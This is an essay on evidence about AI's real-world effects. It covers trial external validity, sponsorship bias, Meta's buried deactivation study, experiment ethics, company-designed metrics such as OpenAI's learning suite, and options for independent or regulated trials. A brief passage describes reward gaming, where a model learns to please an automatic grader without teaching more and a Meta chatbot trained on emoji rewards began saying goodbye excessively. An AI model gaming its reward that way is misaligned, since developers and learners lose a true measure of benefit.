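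Some older results remain informative because the obstacle was how people used the AI. Clinicians in Kenya fully followed only 20 per cent of the red alerts, though 92 per cent of the alerts were at least mostly sound. If clinicians kept following alerts at the same rate, making every alert sound would increase the amount of good advice they followed by at most about 9 per cent. Persuading them to follow alerts twice as often would double it. A newer model might also catch errors that GPT-4o missed, so its total benefit could be larger, but the trial shows that much of the benefit was lost because clinicians didn't follow the alerts. Similarly, a better version of the AI tutor Khanmigo wouldn't help pupils who never write to it.

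METR's first trial found a slowdown of 19 per cent, partly because the models of early 2025 performed badly on large projects. A better model removes that problem, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

Human obstacles aren't permanent either, but removing them may take a redesign. An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician pressed a button and, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, chose one of several prompts. Over three months in 2024, clinicians used it in 46.8 per cent of consultations (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Penda then made the checks automatic. The 2024 figure would therefore have been a very poor guide to how often a later version would review clinicians' notes, and the difference had little to do with the model.

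Users also change. One of the practitioners expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first and perhaps a lot after six months of practice. Another pointed out that a second study of the same people six months later would find them more used to chatbots. If so, an early trial understates what AI can do for experienced users. But search engines and ordinary software are also gaining AI features, so the model's advantage over them may shrink even as it improves. Paskov and colleagues heard complaints that studies often fail to distinguish how well people do with today's AI from how well they will do with it after years of practice.

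### Unusually willing partners

The places that agree to host a trial are often the ones where a programme works best. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) measured this problem using 111 randomized trials of letters that compared American households' energy use with their neighbours'. The trials covered 8.6 million households, and predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. The utilities that joined early tended to serve more environmentally minded areas, and they sent the letters first to households that used a lot of energy and so had more to save.

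Each of the ten early trials could have been correct about its own site. Repeating a trial therefore helps less if enthusiasts also run each new site. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI, but AI trials are open to the same bias. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed mostly recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organizations, social media or targeted invitations. One researcher interested in lawyers tested law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

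The interview study's own sample has a similar weakness. Only 16 of the 53 experts invited took part, and only one of those 16 worked at an AI company. Seven of the 16 studies discussed were about misuse by attackers, not benefits to ordinary users. The interviews are useful for identifying what can go wrong in a trial, but not for estimating how often it does.

Use of the same tool can vary widely between sites, even within one company. In September 2024, clinicians used AI Consult in 80.6 per cent of consultations at Penda's Kangemi clinic and 40.7 per cent at its Umoja 2 clinic (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). If the tool helped equally whenever a clinician used it, a trial at Kangemi alone would have found about twice the benefit of a trial at Umoja 2. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues avoided relying on a single clinic by including all 16,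 but Penda itself is unusual because it is a private company with its own electronic records and had helped design the tool.

The result could change in either direction elsewhere. Members of the Kenyan trial's team told the University of Birmingham that the findings still need testing in richer countries, where care is already better. Doctors there may make fewer errors for AI to catch, but they may also find it easier to act on good advice because they can order a scan or refer the patient the same day.

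### Weaker use at scale

A programme often gets worse as it grows, because the people running it can no longer give each site the same attention. In Sierra Leone, each of the 12 schools had its own monitor, who kept the devices working and reported cancelled lessons and absent teachers to the researchers. The Gemini classes had 871 pupils, so there was one monitor for about every 73 pupils. A ministry that put Gemini into every school in the country would have to pay for similar support or expect more flat batteries and missed lessons.

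Pupils in the Gemini classes used it for about 15 hours on average. If their gain was proportional to use, pupils who used it for only three hours would gain about 0.05 SD instead of 0.258. Schools outside the trial could exceed that estimate, since teachers might improve with practice, but a forecast for a national programme should use the hours that pupils are likely to spend rather than the hours in the trial.

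To find out whether a result holds outside the trial, researchers could choose schools at random from a complete list, including ones that hadn't volunteered, and provide only the support that the government could afford everywhere. The first result would probably be less impressive, so a company with a product to sell has little reason to start with such a trial. Google's team is running similar trials in several countries, which will show how much the effect varies between them. How well those trials predict results in other schools will depend on how the participating schools were chosen.

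### Effects that take years

Some of the most important effects may build up too slowly for any trial so far to detect. Suppose that relying on AI reduced a pupil's unaided writing skill by 0.01 SD each month. After a three-month trial the loss would be 0.03 SD, which even a large study would probably miss. After five years it would be 0.6 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 27th percentile. A benefit that built up equally slowly would be just as easy to miss. The loss might also stop growing if pupils settled into better habits after the first year.

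Mitchell and colleagues list other changes that may appear only with long use, including dependence on a chatbot for company and gradual shifts in a person's beliefs. They point to research linking satellite navigation to a decline in people's sense of direction. But long studies lose participants, and the people who leave may be those the AI has helped or harmed most.

Google's team defends short trials because schools are making decisions about AI now, with very little evidence. That is a fair reason to run short trials, but not to stop collecting data when they end. Researchers could keep testing the same pupils without AI every year, at modest cost. Many of the control pupils would start using AI themselves, so the trial would gradually become a comparison of earlier and later starters. It could still show whether starting early leaves lasting gaps in what pupils can do alone, and that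 will matter long after schools have replaced Gemini 2.5.

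## Whether AI companies should run these trials

Following people for years while a product changes every few months is very hard without help from the company that makes it. But that company has the most to gain from a favorable result. Drug makers have had the same conflict of interest for decades, and there is plenty of evidence on how it affects research.

### What only the company can do

Outside researchers can give people a chatbot or pay them to stop using one, but they can't change how ChatGPT behaves for a random half of its users. In the ImpactBench tests, chatbots nearly always invited the user to keep talking during emotional conversations. Only a company can switch those invitations off for some of its real users and find out whether those users are better off.

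Outsiders can test the underlying model by connecting their own software to it through an API. But the Center for Humane Technology points out that ChatGPT and Claude add their own instructions, interface and choice of model, so the API differs from what ordinary users get. Character.AI doesn't offer researchers an API.

A company can also keep a model version fixed for the length of a study, and it already has everyone's usage records. In the trial of giving up ChatGPT, only about half of the participants shared theirs.

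Companies already randomize product changes, so they could run some of those tests for longer. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* compares technology firms' A/B tests with medical trials and identifies the A/B tests' shorter time horizon as a major difference. It adds that long follow-up becomes feasible when a system already collects the data automatically, as a chatbot company's system does.

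Such a test would need only a tiny share of users. OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and one in 10,000 of them is 90,000 people. Suppose half of those 90,000 kept the same version for a year while the other half got every update, and a tenth of each group answered a questionnaire at the end. With 4,500 answers per group, the smallest difference that the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

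$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{4500}}\approx 0.06\text{ SD},$$

which is about how much people's emotional state improved after six weeks off Facebook. (The 2.8 combines the usual significance threshold with the 80 per cent chance of success.)

The company would have to keep an old model running and would annoy some customers, a few of whom would switch to a rival. The people who answered might also differ from those who didn't. And like most A/B tests, the trial would only compare two versions of the product.

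Meyer (2019) argues in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that organizations that control "the means of randomization", such as health systems, schools and businesses, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. On this view, a company that changes a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people without measuring the effects is taking a risk with their welfare, and a trial would at least reveal those effects.

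### What sponsorship does to results

The main argument against company-run trials is that sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 60 in 100 other studies found a benefit, about 76 in 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence was too limited to show whether sponsored studies also reported harms differently.

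Lundh and colleagues attribute this gap to bias that the standard checks on a study's methods miss. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of those checks, and were better at keeping people from knowing who got which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. The gap could instead have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay mostly for trials of products they have good reason to expect will work.

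According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), sponsors may influence a study through how they frame its questions and design it. An AI company could do this by comparing its tutor with a weak alternative, such as an empty study hour.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared American evaluations of the same education programmes. The average effect was 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. Since the programmes were the same, better products can't explain the difference. But 1.7 is an average, so dividing a particular company's result by it would not give the true effect.

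Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results, and they recommend preregistration. A public record of a trial makes it easier to notice when its results never appear, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a weak comparator.

In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf says that most developers are proud of their products and want a study that makes them look good, but aren't committing fraud. According to St. Cloud State University's summary of the article, she also suspects that a developer is more likely to "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away".

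### The study that Meta stopped

Meta has used the word "pilot" to defend its handling of a study called Project Mercury. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes claims by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of deactivating Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others.

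The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and blamed the findings on negative media coverage of the company. It also alleges that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. According to the filing, one employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

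Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the methodology was flawed. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports his fuller explanation that Meta had designed the study to overcome expectation effects and first ran a pilot to test the design. Stone said the design failed because the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving it.

That is a reasonable scientific objection, given what the sham-AI experiments found about expectations and self-reports. But it applies to nearly every deactivation experiment, and other researchers publish theirs and discuss the problem, as Meta could have done. The filing is also one side's selection from documents that were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Meta has not always kept such work private, since its researchers co-authored the much larger published trial by Allcott and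 colleagues.

In August 2026, a Tennessee jury saw a 2022 message in which a Meta researcher, Thomas Wynter, mentioned that "deprivation studies show wellbeing gains" from not using Facebook (MLex, 2026). A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown how outsiders could misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). People do misread such research, as they did with the Turkish school trial, but if companies publish none of it for this reason, the public has to rely on their marketing alone.

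Even when a company hides nothing, it may give its usual measures of success more weight than its users' welfare. A former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of the effect on core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

### Experiments on people who never agreed

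In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week. It hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group, hid some containing negative words from another, and hid posts at random from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

The effect was tiny, but the experiment caused an outcry when it was published in 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked, had decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

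In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. But as a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US policy that protects research participants. Ordinary A/B tests raise the same issue. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users to consent to these tests and rarely tell users about them.

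People may also dislike experiments themselves. MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them* (2019) quotes Meyer and colleagues' summary of 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in which people often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomized test to find out which was better. If that is right, a company may anger people more by testing a change than by imposing it on everyone.

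Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue instead that people object to an experiment when they object to one of the policies it tests. Suppose 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert alone is unacceptable to 30 per cent, but an experiment that hands out both at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody minds experiments. The researchers reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing the experiment with the policy each person liked less, and found no aversion to experiments. The experiments scored 3.48 for acceptability, and the less-liked policy scored an estimated 3.44. They argue that experiments like Facebook's angered people because those experiments included something objectionable in itself.

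Meyer's team disputes that its analysis had a problem, and later work hasn't settled the matter. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) discusses an attempt to repeat the studies. The aversion reappeared when the researchers copied the original scenario closely, but not consistently when they changed it.

Dietvorst and colleagues' account is more useful to a company because it implies that the company should avoid any condition users would resent by itself. Few people would mind keeping last year's chatbot for a few months, especially if the company told them about it, but many more would mind learning that the company had deliberately given them a more flattering one. In a long trial the company would also need a rule for moving people off the old version if it turned out to be dangerous.

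The obvious solution is to ask for consent first, which still allows random assignment. A company could invite users to join a research panel and hold the lottery among those who agree. In Sierra Leone, Google's team got consent from parents and teachers and agreement from the pupils. The drawback is that users who volunteer may differ from those who don't. There is also a risk that companies will see that Facebook got into trouble over an experiment it had published and wrongly conclude that they should keep their results private. Doing so would have been safer for Facebook but worse for everyone else.

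### When a company designs the yardstick

OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, the system for the large Estonian study, raises a different problem, because OpenAI wants to use it both to measure AI's effects on learners and to "improve models based on those outcomes". The suite includes software that picks out "learning moments" in students' chats and grades them on whether the student achieved their goal and whether the conversation followed good teaching principles. It also tracks students over time and includes established tests from other organizations.

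Training a model to produce good outcomes is desirable if the outcome is what students can do without AI months later. But those results are scarce and take months to arrive, so developers will be tempted to rely on the automatic grades, which are plentiful and immediate. A model could then learn to ask more guiding questions because the grader rewards them, without teaching students more. Similarly, a chatbot that Meta trained to earn heart emojis began saying goodbye too often. OpenAI could guard against this by setting aside some outcomes that never influence training, such as exams written by others.

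Critics have also questioned whether OpenAI should devise the measure. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that needs a new measure to show its product works. RM Compare's *Who Gets to Define “Learning” in an AI World?* (2026) argues that whoever defines the measure influences what counts as learning. RM Compare sells assessment tools, so it has its own interest in who defines the measure.

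The criticism is strongest against the automatic graders, because evaluations of American school programmes tend to find larger effects when the test's makers had a stake in the programme. It is weaker against the suite as a whole, which OpenAI developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford and which can include exam scores supplied by schools. OpenAI is also right that a single exam is a poor measure of persistence or motivation. It plans to release the suite publicly after validating it, which would let others check how well the grades predict learning. When OpenAI announced the suite, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted that no long-term results had been published.

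### What companies do now

Google's arrangement in Sierra Leone has more safeguards. Google engaged Fab AI as evaluator, and a separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, scored the tests. Three Fab AI researchers, Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar, set out the analysis before they had access to the final scores, and they could not alter the results Oxford MeasurEd gave them (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*).

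These safeguards leave some gaps. Fab AI wrote the final report jointly with Google and helped create the teachers' training materials, so it was not a detached observer. The plan named two main estimates to be read together, one for every pupil who took the final test and one for those who had also taken the first. The main text of *Teaching with Gemini*, however, gives a single headline figure. The plan also promised to publish the analysis code, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of trials in economics, shows no program files or available data.

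The company's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), was more positive than the report. The announcement treats pupils' high use of Gemini as a sign that they enjoyed coming to class more. But Gemini was part of the timetable, so high use mostly shows that they attended their maths lessons. Lundh and colleagues found a similar gap between results and conclusions in sponsored medical studies.

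Ghahramani promises that Google will publish the results of further trials as they finish. *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on science achievement* (Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman) describes one of them, a preregistered science trial in India, again with Fab AI as evaluator. It matters that Google keeps this promise for disappointing trials too. If the true effect everywhere were the 0.258 SD found in Sierra Leone, only about six in ten trials with the same precision would reach statistical significance. Anyone who saw only the significant results would think Gemini more reliable than it is.

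OpenAI relies more on partnerships. Its Learning Lab brings together outside researchers. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* lists the lab's goals, which include informing the product and collaborations that last beyond any one model. OpenAI has committed to sharing the Estonian findings publicly but has not given a date. It also reports that 9 in 10 educators surveyed in Kazakhstan find ChatGPT Edu useful and that active users there sent 1.5 million prompts in a month. OpenAI calls these figures "concrete signals of positive impact", but they measure satisfaction and use, which are weak evidence of benefit.

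OpenAI helped pay for one study of AI Consult, and PATH sponsored a more independent trial. Both found better clinical records, so OpenAI's involvement doesn't seem to have produced that result, though PATH's trial focused more on what happened to patients. PATH didn't need OpenAI to switch anything on or off, because Penda controlled the software that its clinicians used. Independent trials are easiest when a clinic, school or employer decides who gets the AI. The World Bank tested Microsoft's Copilot in Nigerian schools in much the same way.

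Microsoft ran its own trial of GitHub Copilot. Anthropic has released BLOOM, an open-source template for testing how models behave over long conversations. It helps outsiders examine chatbots but doesn't measure what happens to users. Meta's published tests of its chatbots mostly measure engagement and users' reactions.

### Who could run them instead

Companies could run trials alone or with partners, give independent researchers a guaranteed right to run them, or wait for a regulator to require them. The comparison below is a judgement based on the cases above.

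| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | Credibility | Access to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Fastest, since it can extend existing A/B tests | Low | Low, unless it publishes its plan and every result | Complete |
| Company with outside partners | Slower, because partners must agree a plan | Moderate | Better if outsiders hold the scores and can publish freely | Nearly complete, on the company's terms |
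| Independent, with guaranteed access | Slow at first, faster once the system exists | Moderate, but someone else must pay | High | Depends on what the company guarantees |
| Required by a regulator | Slowest to set up | Highest, including enforcement | High if the regulator checks the design | Backed by law |

Guaranteed access has a modest precedent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes how outside researchers used Meta's ad-testing tool to compare messages about Covid-19 vaccination in six countries. Meta randomly assigned users to messages and gave the researchers only totals, so they never saw anyone's personal data. An AI company could build a similar tool that lets approved researchers vary one setting among users who have agreed to take part. The researchers would have to trust the company's random assignment, and they would need a better measure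 of benefit than clicks, the only outcome the vaccine study could measure.

Access is also less useful if the company decides what the researchers may reveal, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The company and the researchers should therefore agree before the trial begins that the researchers can publish whatever they find, with narrow exceptions for security and privacy.

None of these arrangements makes a year-long trial fit a release cycle of a few months. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, based on a trial in a different field, concludes that long, rigorous studies don't suit commercial schedules. It proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmarks predict what happens with real people. It also found that the main obstacle was a shortage of skilled staff rather than of money, and especially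 of people who can organize a trial.

In education, a company could enroll a new group of pupils in a trial every six months and follow each group for a year or more. The model tested would be out of date by the time each result arrived, but the result would show which of the company's quick tests had predicted real learning, and developers could use those tests for the next release. They would need to keep checking the tests against trial results, because a test that predicted learning for one model may fail to do so for another model trained to pass it.

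### Rules about risk and rules about benefit

Drug makers generally have to show regulators that a new medicine works and that its risks are acceptable. The main rules for general-purpose AI are about risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers to share safety information, mostly with governments, and companies that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to evaluate models for serious dangers before release. Neither requires a company to show that its users are better off. Software sold as a medical device is a partial exception. Regulators also consider whether it works, but many devices reach the market because they resemble an existing one.

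Requiring trials before release, as regulators do for drugs, would be difficult for general assistants. People use ChatGPT for thousands of purposes, so it isn't clear which benefit OpenAI would have to prove, and a model might be obsolete before its trial finished. Users would also miss out on any benefits of the model during the trial. It would be more practical to require evidence for specific claims. Regulators could require a company that advertises better exam results or better health to register a trial in advance and publish the outcome.

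Buyers can also demand evidence. According to The Hechinger Report, low-achieving American schools with disadvantaged pupils can get federal school-improvement money only if they choose programmes that have shown positive effects in rigorous tests. This rule gives developers a reason to run trials but also to exaggerate the results, so it works well only if buyers check who ran the study and what the control group used.

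Governments that buy AI for whole school systems have more leverage than a single school. OpenAI's education programme includes Estonia, Greece, Kazakhstan and several other countries. A ministry joining it could randomly choose which schools get ChatGPT first, have its own examiners test pupils in every school, and make publishing the results a condition of the contract.
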